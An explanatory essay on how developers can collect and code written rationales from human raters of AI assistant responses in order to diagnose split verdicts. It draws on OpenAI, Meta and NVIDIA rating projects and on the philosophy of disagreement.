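# Collecting and coding written rationales from human raters of AI responses

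## What is a rationale, and what could it tell us about a split verdict?

Developers of AI assistants rely on people to judge the assistants' responses. A rater reads a request with one or more possible responses and gives a verdict by choosing a response, ranking several, or approving or disapproving of one. Raters nearly all agree on many requests, but they split on others. The vote count shows the size of a split but not its cause. To look for the cause, researchers can ask each rater for a rationale, a short written reason for the verdict. They can then code the rationales by labelling each one with the considerations it mentions, such as a risk to a third party or the user's right to run her own life, and compare the labels on the two sides.

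Developers often want verdicts in order to test or improve a behavioural principle, a written rule or standard for how an AI system should act. OpenAI publishes a long collection of such principles, the Model Spec, and Anthropic trains its models on a document it calls a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec to a legal constitution because its drafters cannot foresee every case, so somebody has to add rulings and clarifications as new cases arise. OpenAI believes a more intelligent model would not remove this need, because intelligence alone does not settle which value should take priority.

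The trouble shows up in hard cases, where a principle gives no clear answer or reasonable people differ. To help identify them, *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) uses a classification from earlier work by Buyl and colleagues. It separates cases where all the relevant principles favour the same response, cases where at least two conflict, and cases where none is decisive. When principles conflict or none is decisive, whoever applies them has to use discretion to decide which one to override or whether any of them really matters, and two careful people can decide differently.

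### Twelve votes to eight

In an invented case, a user pastes in her partner's messages and asks the assistant whether he is lying. One of the developer's principles is to respect the privacy of people outside the conversation, such as the partner. Twenty raters consider whether the assistant should help by going through the messages and commenting on them. Twelve approve and eight object.

The developer now knows that 60 per cent of the raters approve, but has learned almost nothing about how to repair the principle. The eight may have pictured a different situation from the twelve who approved, or the twelve may have relied on a false belief about what the assistant can do. The two groups may also have understood the case in the same way but cared about different things. Any of these explanations could produce the same split, and under at least one of them it would be wrong to add a line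 permitting this kind of help.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement among people who label data, describes a further weakness of majorities. On a complex task, non-experts may outnumber experts, and a majority label can hide what a minority sees. If two of the eight objectors had counselled people in controlling relationships, a developer would want to hear from them before counting them as two votes.

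Unanimous approval would not prove the principle sound either. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that agreement among annotators, the people who label data or judge AI outputs, is at best evidence that a measurement is repeatable. Annotators can agree because they all make the same mistake about the concept. All twenty raters might have approved while taking "privacy" in a sense that the principle's drafters never intended. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, add that people may pick the same label while interpreting a text differently, so the twelve who approve may understand the principle in different ways.

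The source of the disagreement is therefore what matters for fixing the labeling process. Harvey and colleagues argue for finding it because problems that look identical in the finished labels need different changes to the process. A manager who blames every disagreement on carelessness will retrain or reject the annotators and leave a faulty instruction in place.

### Ambiguity, facts and values

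A split can turn on ambiguity, on differing beliefs about facts, or on differing values.

Ambiguity produces what philosophers call a verbal dispute. In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers borrows William James's example of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved. As a first approximation, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression. One can test for this by settling the meaning and seeing whether any dispute remains, though he grants that the test makes an imperfect definition. He also warns against treating all such disputes as trivial. Whether someone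 has broken a law may depend on what a word in it covers, and behavioural principles resemble laws in this respect.

The unclear wording may be in the case or in the principle, and which one it is affects how to fix the problem. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) illustrates the difference with two labelling tasks. In "Berlin decided ...", an annotator could label Berlin as a place or as an organisation, and better guidelines would settle the choice. When a post contains a reclaimed slur, the guidelines may be clear, but the annotator cannot tell whether the post is hate speech without knowing who wrote it.

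In the invented case, "her partner's messages" could mean messages he sent to her, or messages he sent to someone else that she found on his phone. An objector who assumed she found them on his phone might write, "She must have gone through his phone to get these." A rater who assumed he sent them to her would see no snooping. The principle's wording may be fine, and the remedy is to rewrite the case to state where the messages came from, then collect fresh verdicts. But real users leave out such details too. OpenAI points out that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation, so a developer that clarifies the case for its raters may still need a rule for what the assistant should do when it cannot tell.

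A principle can be ambiguous even when the case is fully described. Suppose everyone knows the partner sent the messages to the user. A rater who approves might write, "Nobody new will see these, so his privacy isn't affected." Another might object that analyzing the partner's messages without his knowledge invades his privacy, whoever sees the result. They agree about what the assistant would do but disagree about whether "privacy" covers scrutiny as well as disclosure. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model applying the rule "minimize harm" might count only physical harm or might include emotional and reputational harm.

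Here the developer should rewrite the principle, either by defining the term or by attaching decided cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends attaching cases, on the ground that rules alone cannot settle how they should be interpreted. But He and colleagues observe that even a well-drafted rule can be read inconsistently in new contexts, and that lawmakers sometimes choose open wording deliberately, to win agreement or to allow for situations they cannot foresee. OpenAI is stricter about its own document, which it wants to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them".

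A text can also be at fault when its wording is clear. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) separates ambiguity of interpretation from contradiction between principles. If the developer in the example also tells the assistant to give users the help they ask for, both instructions may be clear, yet the assistant cannot fully obey both. Better drafting can record which instruction takes priority, but somebody has to make that value judgment first.

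Writers who separate facts from values usually cite the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, who distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates the distinction with two medical researchers. They disagree in belief if both want to cure a disease but differ over whether a treatment would do it. They disagree in attitude if they agree that two treatments may each cure a different disease but differ over which disease should get the limited money.

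If the raters in the invented case disagree about facts, one might object, "You can't tell from a few texts whether someone is lying, so she'll end up accusing him on a guess." A rater on the other side may expect the assistant to catch contradictions that the user missed. Both could mean the same thing by privacy and care equally about both partners. They need evidence about how well assistants detect deceit in written messages and what users do with the answers. If that evidence exists, the developer can give it to the raters and ask again. Otherwise, someone has to collect it, because rewording the principle would not settle the dispute.

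A dispute about values could remain after all of this. One rater writes, "She has to decide whether to stay with him, and that matters more than his wish to keep his texts between the two of them." Another thinks it wrong to judge a man who is not there to answer, even when doing so would help her. They might agree on every relevant fact. According to an Oxford University Press summary of Stevenson's argument, perfect agreement over facts may leave the conflict of attitudes, and so the ethical dispute, unresolved. The developer can then decide the matter itself, preferably in public and with its reasons, or let the assistant's behaviour vary to accommodate both views. OpenAI's Model Spec allows for such variation by separating hard rules from defaults that users or the businesses building on its models may override.

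Stevenson thought that moral disagreements almost always involve both belief and attitude. In his example of a wage negotiation, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the union wants higher pay and the company does not, but they also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford. People's attitudes help determine which facts they raise. A rater who feels for the absent partner has more reason to mention that lie detection is unreliable, so a single rationale can contain both a factual claim and the value that led the rater to make it.

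The border between ambiguity and values is also unclear. Chalmers notes that words such as "torture" carry so much moral weight that a dispute over what they cover matters in practice. "Privacy" may well be such a word. If the developer announces that "privacy" covers only disclosure, some of the eight might withdraw their objection. Others might reply that the principle is then too weak, and that their disagreement was about values from the start.

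Some categories that annotation researchers use are too coarse for this purpose. Harvey and colleagues define subjectivity as dependence on an annotator's implicit values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions, which doesn't separate beliefs that evidence could correct from values that it might not change. Their scheme also covers two problems outside the present division: annotators who fail to follow the instructions, and annotators from the wrong population, as when an AI system produces labels that were supposed to express human preferences. If a rater objects to the principle without having read it, the objection doesn't reveal a flaw in the principle, and the remedy is to change how raters are trained or selected.

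### Justification and causal report

All of this assumes that a rationale helps identify what the disagreement is about. Whether it does depends on what the rater has written, because "Why did you object?" can mean two different things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes a normative reason, which counts in favour of an action, from a motivating reason, for which someone acts. In its example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it and may also be her reason for doing so. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. Reducing obesity would be just as good a reason for the tax, but it would not have influenced her decision.

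People also give verdicts for reasons, so the distinction applies here too. Suppose an objector writes, "He isn't here to give his side." That is a fair point against helping, whoever makes it, and it may have been her reason for objecting. Or perhaps a former boyfriend once searched her phone, the request made her recoil, and she thought of the partner's side only when the form asked for a reason. Fatigue at the end of a long session might also explain her verdict, though it doesn't support an objection and wasn't her reason for making one.

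A rationale can be read as a justification for a verdict or as a report of what caused it. Anyone can assess whether the point it gives supports the verdict, but whether that point produced the verdict is a question about the history of one judgement. A point can do either without the other. For example, a rater may have objected because she believed that the user had taken the messages from his phone. If he had in fact sent them to the user, her belief produced the verdict but, being false, did not support it.

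Several uses of rationales need only the justification. Drafters looking for considerations they overlooked can use any rationale, sincere or not, because a factual claim about lie detection, for example, is true or false whether or not it swayed the person who made it. Rationales can also help drafters find loose wording. If a competent reader can defend the view that "privacy" covers scrutiny, the text permits that reading, even if she thought of it after voting. And a developer that decides in favour of helping should reply to the objectors' best arguments, even if those arguments weren't what first led them to object.

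Other uses depend on the rationale correctly reporting what caused the verdict. A developer relies on this when predicting that a clearer definition of privacy will change the objectors' minds, or when describing them as people who put the absent partner first. Anyone who trains a model on rationales in the hope that it will learn how people reach their verdicts also relies on it, as does, at least in part, anyone diagnosing the source of a split. If the objectors all cite the unreliability of lie detection but would also object to a perfect lie detector, evidence about accuracy will not change their verdicts. They may still be honest, since psychologists have found grounds to doubt that people always know what led them to a judgment.

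## How have AI projects asked raters for their reasons?

Raters' reasons depend partly on how a project asks for them. OpenAI collected reasons to help it revise the Model Spec, Meta wanted data on how preferences differ between people, and NVIDIA wanted reliable verdicts for training. Their instructions and rules for discarding data differed accordingly, which affects what anyone can learn from the reasons about splits between raters.

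### OpenAI's collective alignment study

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged responses to requests where the best behaviour was open to dispute. About a third of them lived in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write their justifications in their native language.

The researchers chose synthetic requests that touched on the Model Spec's more subjective principles, and each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 of them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release of data from the same study, reproduces several of the requests. One user asks whether universal basic income would help the American economy. Another, a manager, thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued.

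Each request came with four responses. OpenAI generated three to cover different realistic opinions about the best answer and took the fourth from GPT-4o, one of its chat models. Participants ranked the four, explained their choices in writing and scored some ready-made criteria for a good response. They could also write their own criteria.

OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Spec, to find where participants' views differed from the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI called a proposed change a clarification if participants wanted behaviour that fitted the Spec's existing principles but the wording could be read another way. It called the proposal a change of principle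 if they wanted behaviour that conflicted with those principles. The ranking model may have caused some of the disagreements, since OpenAI acknowledges that another model might apply the Spec differently and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this one.

OpenAI used the justifications to propose rule changes in two ways, one automated and one led by a researcher. In the automated method, a reasoning model examined the rankings and justifications from cases where participants and the Spec diverged, then drafted changes to the Spec. The ranking model applied the amended text, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to those of the participants. The justifications were not used in this selection. OpenAI gave the drafting model conversations both in large batches and one at a time, which allowed closer examination, and the resulting proposals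 overlapped substantially.

In the other method, a researcher read through the participants' preferences and drafted the changes. A reasoning model then classified the written justifications as supporting, opposing or not addressing the intent behind each change. OpenAI found that the researcher could notice points that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent. But relying on a researcher becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

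A rater's justification for a judgment about one case may not show whether they would accept a general rule. In the invented case about the partner's messages, one rater wrote that nobody new would see them, so the partner's privacy wasn't affected. A model might count this as support for a rule that privacy covers only disclosure. The rater may never have considered such a rule, and might reject it if the assistant were searching the partner's medical records. OpenAI admits that deciding whether such justifications support a general change "is not an exact science", and that finding the true answer would require asking people about the change. It did not check its final proposals with the participants.

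OpenAI also focused on preferences the participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. The study collected reasons from people who disagreed with one another, but used those reasons mainly to compare the crowd with the Spec. Participants also judged each case in isolation, so someone who wanted looser rules on erotica did not have to weigh that against children's safety.

Hitzig and colleagues describe the work on criteria in more detail. After ranking the responses, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that a response should do what the criterion described, and a negative rating meant that it should not. Ratings farther from zero meant that the participant cared more. Language-model classifiers then removed unusable entries, leaving 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. The discarded entries included "+1" and "I like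 this", which express approval without giving a reason.

The criteria make some conflicts easy to see. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion excludes moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another calls for relevant Islamic context. But a criterion describes a good response, not why someone wants it, and people can want the same response for different reasons. On average, participants favoured warning the hiring manager about the legal risks of discrimination. Some may have been thinking of the women who would lose jobs, and others of the trouble the manager could get into. Hitzig and colleagues found that the criteria predicted other people's rankings better than chance, but that doesn't show which of these motives participants had.

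Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that ready-made criteria may anchor participants or miss concerns specific to a request. Letting participants add criteria helps capture the missed concerns, but they never saw each other's additions, so each added criterion has a rating only from the person who wrote it. If one objector adds a criterion about the absent partner, a developer cannot tell how many of the others would have endorsed it.

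### Meta's Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a dataset Meta released for research on differing preferences. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, a rater chose the best of four responses. Raters gave written reasons for 44 per cent of their choices, more than 100,000 in total.

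At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in the dataset, which makes it useful for studying disagreement between raters. In PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 raters, only one person judged each prompt. If one rater likes a cautious answer about changing careers and another likes a bold answer about a holiday, the raters may have different preferences, or the two prompts may call for different answers. When ten people judge the same responses to the same prompt, differences in the material cannot explain why their choices differ. Researchers can then compare the reasons of those who chose one response with the reasons of those who chose another.

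Ten raters is still few when their votes can divide four ways and fewer than half of the votes come with a reason. If the explanations were spread evenly, a prompt with ten raters would have four or five, which is only two or three for each side of an even split. That is too few to describe either side in a single case. A developer who wanted to understand the twelve-to-eight vote in the invented case would do better to ask all twenty raters for a reason.

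Whether a split among raters shows up depends on the responses they are given. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a response that affirms the user's faith, and others a secular one. If all the responses are secular, the votes cannot show this difference, and raters have little reason to mention it in their rationales. When the researchers sampled sets of four responses independently from a model, only 15 per cent of the sets, averaged across models, included a response that reflected traditional values. When they asked a model to write four responses with diverse values together, the figure rose to 60 per cent. They used this method to build Community Alignment.

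Meta told raters to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. But it excluded politics, hate speech, misinformation, health and human rights when it generated its ready-made prompts. Raters could raise such subjects in their own prompts, and the instructions mentioned religion and politics as possible topics. The overlap comes from the ready-made prompts, however, so it mostly covers everyday requests, such as writing help, travel plans and career advice. It leaves out many of the cases that people drafting a behavioural principle find hard.

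Two thirds of the comparisons were not in English, but Meta required English explanations so that its contractor could audit them across all five countries. A rater less comfortable in English may give a simpler reason than the one she has in mind, or have a chatbot write the explanation. A researcher could then mistake a difference in English fluency between two countries for a difference in what people there care about. OpenAI's participants did not face this problem, but someone has to translate their justifications or code them in several languages.

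### NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets

An earlier NVIDIA dataset shows how much can be lost when training data is prepared. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) believed *HelpSteer2-Preference* was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with justifications written by people. Three to five raters compared two responses to each request. They scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then recorded which was better and by how much, and justified the choice. Under the guidelines, they were to give most weight to whether a response followed the user's instructions, then to correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order.

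NVIDIA wanted the verdicts to train reward models, which score responses so that another model can learn to write better ones. Strong disagreement was unhelpful for this purpose, so Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest verdicts on each task and dropped the task if even those were too far apart, which removed 10 per cent of tasks. On their scale, −3 means that the first response is much better and 3 that the second is. They give the example of a task with verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3, which they would drop. They would keep a task with verdicts of −3, 2, 2 and 3, but discard the −3, the only verdict in favour of the first response. The filtering raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

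In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of filter for a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. They took a large disagreement to mean that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. Someone repairing a principle would want to see those tasks. They also told raters to skip requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice, which excludes many hard cases. The released data still includes milder splits, such as tasks where some raters slightly preferred one response and others slightly preferred the other.

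The 2024 form did not allow a tie between two acceptable responses, but some raters wrote that the responses were equal. Wang and colleagues excluded these justifications, along with others that did not clearly state a preference, because they wanted all the justifications in a similar format. The excluded group made up 7.6 per cent of the total. Justifications that call the responses equal are useful for studying splits between raters, because they show that a rater's vote overstates how far she disagrees with the other side.

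### Did the guidance work, or did raters repeat it?

In 2024, Wang and colleagues used a language model to identify which factors the justifications mentioned. They asked it yes-or-no questions about each justification, such as whether it discussed how truthful or friendly the responses were. The model classified 90.1 per cent of the justifications as mentioning factors close to the five attributes that raters had scored. It classified only 5.9 per cent as mentioning what the researchers called stylistic factors, such as friendliness, humour and persuasiveness, and 1.4 per cent as mentioning agreement with the user's views or writing style. Wang and colleagues concluded that their guidance had got raters to concentrate on the substance of the responses.

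That may be right. Raters who know that correctness outranks presentation can learn to disregard a pleasant tone, and the guidelines came with worked examples. But the raters had also just scored both responses on helpfulness, correctness and the other attributes, so the approved terms were fresh in their minds when they wrote their justifications. A rater drawn to a warm response could easily have written that it was clearer. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which stylistic and sycophantic factors substantially influenced human judgments. Raters would write the same justifications under either explanation, so counting them cannot show which is correct. A better test would be whether raters still favoured the friendlier response when the two were equally correct and complete.

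The low figure for style also depends on how the researchers sorted the factors. The model found "well written" in 38 per cent of justifications, and the researchers counted it as close to helpfulness. The model found "concise" in about 20 per cent, and they counted that as close to verbosity. Many readers would call both matters of style.

Wang and colleagues also counted keywords. They found a word from their correctness list, such as "accurate" or "wrong", in only 12.9 per cent of the justifications, whereas the language model found correctness or completeness in 61.4 per cent. The 2025 team applied the same list to the same dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, and reported 67.7 per cent. The large gap between the two keyword counts is a reason to give little weight to the absolute figures. Comparisons within the 2025 analysis are safer, because one team applied the same procedure to both datasets.

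Those comparisons suggest that instructions affect what people mention. For programming tasks in HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA told raters to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established styles. Length or detail came up in 38.0 per cent of justifications for these tasks, compared with 31.3 per cent for general tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the instructions. But the instructions may have made raters look harder at the code's comments, in which case the justifications accurately reported what the raters had considered.

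Auditing explanations can further narrow the range of reasons in a dataset. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected reasons from 599 people about whether messages drafted by an AI assistant revealed sensitive information. They used a language model to check every explanation and flag, among other faults, any that judged the drafts only by style. They then manually reviewed raters with many flags and removed those whose work they confirmed was poor. Flagging explanations based only on style makes sense in a dataset about privacy, but it could count against a rater who honestly reports choosing a message because it was more polite. If such raters were removed, the remaining reasons would understate how much style influenced people's choices.

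### Length and wording

HelpSteer3-Preference asked for a justification of one or two sentences, while its predecessor set no such limit. The average justification fell from 483 characters to 215. The share that mentioned correctness fell from 67.7 to 49.4 per cent, and the share that used words for helpfulness fell from 39.2 to 16.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute these declines to the difference in length. The limit cannot fully explain the length, because raters on multilingual tasks wrote only 144 characters on average under the same instruction. The two datasets also used different requests and, in part, different contractors.

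Even so, a point's absence from a short rationale is weak evidence that the rater didn't consider it. In two sentences, an objector in the invented case might mention that lie detection is unreliable and omit that the partner cannot answer for himself. If the eight objectors wrote at length and the twelve who approved wrote one line each, the objectors would seem to have weighed more considerations. A researcher comparing the two sides should give everyone the same length limit and check whether one side wrote more.

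Tamber and colleagues required raters to write at least 12 words, and at least six more to describe each leak or omission they marked. A minimum length keeps out empty answers, but a rater whose honest answer is "it's just wrong" has to add something, and the extra words may give a reason she did not have when she judged the case.

The HelpSteer3 guidelines also prescribed much of the wording. Raters had to open by naming the better response and stating how much better it was, and to avoid vague statements and first-person phrases such as "I think that". These rules make rationales easy to process, but they also make a judgment read like a description of the two responses. A rater could write that a response ignores the absent partner's side, but she would find it harder to write that she once had her own phone searched and hated it, even though that might better explain her verdict. Developers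 who want to know the causes of verdicts should permit the first person and ask raters what led to their choice. Those who want arguments for improving a principle need only ask raters to justify their choice.

### Free text, menus and criteria

Free text lets raters raise points that the researchers did not foresee, but the wording of the request can still steer them. Tamber and colleagues asked what would be appropriate or helpful to share with the recipient, and what would feel "invasive, unnecessary, or risky" for the person concerned. This question already contains most of the relevant considerations. When many explanations then mention invasiveness, some raters may have mentioned it only because the question did.

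A menu of considerations gives both sides the same options, so a researcher can count how many people on each side endorse a point. It also spares raters from writing. But people may tick a consideration because it looks respectable. Ready-made criteria, like those in the OpenAI study, are a menu of what a good response would do, and they have the same weakness.

Yet seeing the options can also help people recognise what matters to them. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes a small test in which five computer science students each chose a request from the CoVal data, ranked four answers and wrote down what an ideal answer should do. They then examined the separate decisions that go into an answer. One of them realised that it was "really important" to avoid treating the model as human, a point that ranking had not brought out. The student may have already held this conviction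 or may have adopted it because the display suggested it, and five people are too few to tell how often either happens. Researchers can keep the benefits of both formats by collecting free text and locking it before they show the menu. They can then see which considerations a rater volunteered and which she endorsed only after seeing them.

### One response or a contrast

Some requests for reasons concern a single response, and others ask why one response is better than another. The answers can be very different. Suppose two responses in the invented case both go through the partner's messages, but one declares him a liar and the other only lists inconsistencies. A rater who thinks the assistant should not read the messages at all would probably choose the list and explain that it is less accusatory. Her main objection applies to both responses, so she may not mention it when comparing them.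 Asking her to assess each response separately would give her a place to record it.

Separate assessments also have a drawback, because a rater may praise features that didn't affect her choice. HelpSteer3-Preference used both formats. Raters wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful each response was, without mentioning the other one, and then gave the short justification of their preference. Tamber and colleagues similarly asked raters to detail what each message leaked or left out and to give an overall explanation.

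Showing responses side by side can blur the difference between the two formats. The raters in Tamber and colleagues' study did not see the full records the assistant had drawn on, so when they marked a message as leaving something out, they relied largely on what the other message contained. A judgment that seems to be about one response may therefore change if that response is paired with a different one.

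Ranking four responses involves six pairwise comparisons, and a single explanation rarely covers them all. A participant in the OpenAI study might explain why her favourite came first without saying why she put another response last. If raters disagree about whether that last response is acceptable, a researcher would need to ask about it directly.

### What did the rater assume?

None of these projects describes asking raters separately what they had assumed about the case. The HelpSteer3 guidelines come closest, with a checkbox for responses that should have addressed a false premise, mistake or ambiguity in the request. Raters could tick it only when the failure made the response confusing or misleading. Raters were supposed to leave the box empty if a response followed a natural interpretation of an ambiguous request, so two raters could read the request differently without either recording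 their interpretation.

A rationale sometimes reveals an assumption by chance. In a sample annotation that Tamber and colleagues reproduce, a healthcare administrator asks the assistant to email a school's assistant principal about a boy's vision test. One draft of the email also copies in the school nurse. The rater marks this as a leak, explaining that the user did not ask for it and that the boy and his mother might want to keep the information from the nurse. But in the story, the nurse had asked the administrator for medical clearance. The rater may have overlooked this, or thought the nurse was entitled to the clearance but not to the rest of the email. Revising the story would help prevent the oversight but would not resolve a disagreement about what a nurse should see.

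A short follow-up question could separate these possibilities. For the invented case, a developer could ask, "Where do you think the user got these messages?" and offer the answers "he sent them to her", "she found them on his phone" and "I didn't think about it". The last option is for raters who made no assumption and would otherwise have to invent one. Asking after the verdict avoids alerting raters to the ambiguity before they judge, though some may then pick the answer that best fits their verdict. The developer could also ask whether a different answer would have changed the verdict, but raters may predict this wrongly.

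### When a language model writes the rationale

All of these methods assume that raters wrote their own reasons. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from paid online workers reported seeing answers written by a language model. This count does not show what share of answers came from models. The other 56 researchers may have designed their studies well, missed the problem, or never looked for it.

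Writing style was the most common clue. Of the 44 researchers, 63.6 per cent had noticed prose that sounded like AI, and 43.2 per cent had noticed overly fluent or generic answers. Nearly a third had seen different workers give very similar answers. None of these signs is conclusive. Some respondents pointed out that careful prompting can make a model's text hard to distinguish from a person's, and a fluent human writer may wrongly arouse suspicion.

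Any estimate of language model use also depends on what counts as use. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) counted a participant as a user if a model had helped with at least one open-ended answer, whether it wrote the whole answer or only tidied the grammar. For rationales, the difference between these kinds of help is important. A rater who objects that the partner cannot defend himself, and asks a chatbot to correct her English, has still supplied the reason herself. If she pastes in the case and asks for a reason to object, the reason comes from the chatbot. Several objectors who did this might submit much the same paragraph about third-party privacy, and a researcher would count an argument one model tends to produce as a concern that several people shared.

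Researchers have tried to discourage raters from using AI to write their explanations. NVIDIA prohibited copying from AI tools but let raters check facts with a search engine, and its contractors took steps to enforce the ban. Meta removed raters whom it suspected of using AI to write their explanations. The *Penny for Your Prompts* team tested a version of its survey that asked people not to use language models, but did not enforce the request. Such warnings may give participants the idea of using AI, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Some researchers therefore prefer to let participants disclose their AI use, or to allow it openly, so that they know which answers it affected.

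Tamber and colleagues showed raters AI-generated text only after they had submitted their labels, preference and explanation. The text was a model's summary of the information in each message, with no view on whether sharing it was appropriate. Raters could then revise anything they had written. The summary can help raters notice real oversights, but it can also lead them to add its wording to their explanations. A project that copies this design should keep both the first version and the revision, because only the first shows what the rater came up with before seeing the summary.

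## How are written reasons turned into codes?

A developer can read the rationales behind a twelve-to-eight vote in a few minutes, but with thousands she needs a way to count what they contain. Keyword counts are easy to run but miss points that raters make in unexpected words, as the HelpSteer figures suggest. Social scientists usually have coders read each rationale and label it from a codebook, a list of codes with definitions, examples and rules for applying them. The coders can be people or language models.

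### Building the codebook

The researcher first decides whether to label whole rationales or the separate claims within them. Suppose an objector in the invented case writes, "He isn't here to give his side, and you can't tell from a few texts whether someone is lying." A coder can label the whole rationale with two considerations, or divide it into two claims and label each. Dividing helps when a rationale makes one point for helping and another against, but the coders must then agree on where each claim begins and ends. Labeling the whole rationale is usually enough for comparing two sides of a vote, because the developer wants to know how many raters raised a point and counts each rater once, however often they repeat it.

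Codes can come from theory, from reading a sample, or from both. *Why be moral?*, a study of children's motives for helping and not harming others, based its codes on about 40 randomly chosen transcripts and on earlier coding systems. *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* started with categories its research question required, such as fairness, and refined them after reading the children's answers. In the invented case, codes for privacy and the user's freedom to run her own life would come from theory, but a code for "it isn't a chatbot's place to judge a relationship" would come only from reading the rationales. The sample should include plenty of rationales from each side, since a codebook drafted mostly from the majority's reasons may leave the minority's under "other".

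Many rationales contain more than one reason, so coders need to be able to apply several codes to each. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the coder picked only the most prominent category in each explanation, which is simple but discards any second reason. For *Inclusion of Refugee Peers*, coders applied up to three codes and divided one point among them, so two codes counted as half a point each. This stops people who give several reasons from dominating the totals. But an objector who mentions both privacy and unreliable lie detection would count as only half a mention of privacy, so a developer who wants to know how many objectors raised privacy should count each of them as one.

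Each code needs a rule for what to include and what to leave out. A code for third-party privacy might apply when a rater cites the partner's control over his messages as a reason for or against helping. It would include "he never agreed to this" and exclude "he can't defend himself", which belongs under fairness to an absent person. Without exclusions, codes overlap. *ChatGPT for Automated Qualitative Research* describes this problem in one coding scheme, where near-identical examples about seeking advice or support appeared in three categories. That scheme had the poorest agreement in its group, and its miscellaneous category had the lowest agreement of all.

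Coders should not know the rater's verdict, because it can change how they read the rationale. A coder who knows that the rater objected will read "his texts are private" as her objection, while one who knows that she approved may read it as a passing concession and leave it uncoded. The codes for raters who approved and raters who objected will then differ partly because the coder expected them to. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked people which of three AI advisers they preferred and why, then shuffled the explanations and kept the choices in a separate file that no coder saw. Rationales often reveal the verdict anyway. Those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 open by naming the better response, so a researcher would have to remove that sentence before coding.

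Hiding the verdict also keeps coders from assuming that a consideration supports only one side. Park and colleagues wrote advice on whether to attend a friend's birthday or stay in to prepare for work, and used care for the friend to support either choice. One can show care by attending, or by staying in to avoid overextending oneself and souring the friendship. In the invented case, concern for the user could likewise lead one rater to help her and another to protect her from a false accusation. Coders should record the consideration and, where the text makes it clear, whether the rater counts it for or against helping.

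A coder's own values can also affect how they code a rationale. When Park and colleagues tested their written advice, they asked 42 people to identify the value behind each piece without seeing the intended answer. They required at least 85 per cent accuracy, with a gap in accuracy of no more than 5 per cent between people who shared the value and people who did not. A coding project could similarly check whether coders who would have approved of the AI response find the same considerations in a rationale as coders who would have objected to it.

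Two coders should then label the same rationales separately, and the researcher should measure their agreement before they discuss the labels. The coders can then settle differences by discussion or by asking a third coder. Some differences will come from a vague coding rule, and others from an ambiguous rationale such as "it feels invasive", which might refer to the partner's privacy or the tone of the response. For ambiguous rationales, an "unclear" code is more accurate than a forced choice.

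Finally, the researcher freezes the codebook and applies it to rationales that were not used to draft it. Otherwise she could keep adjusting a definition until the two sides looked different, perhaps without noticing. Hong and colleagues applied an existing codebook to two new datasets in which people had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained why. A second coder labelled 100 explanations from each dataset, and agreement was about as high as on the data the codebook was made for.

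### Separate codes for assumptions and values

Four of the eight objectors might mention privacy. Two believe the user searched her partner's phone. The other two know that he sent her the messages and object to a machine examining them. If all four get the code "privacy", the developer may see only a difference in values and miss that two of the objections come from an unclear case.

The codebook therefore needs one set of codes for what raters believe about the facts of the case and another for what they think matters. The rationale "She must have gone through his phone to get these" would get the code "assumes messages came from his phone". It would also get a privacy code only if the rater treats the search as a wrong to him. Most rationales will not state where the messages came from, and coders should record that as "not stated". If they instead fill the gap with an assumption that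 would make sense of the rater's reasoning, the codes will include the coders' own theory of why raters disagreed.

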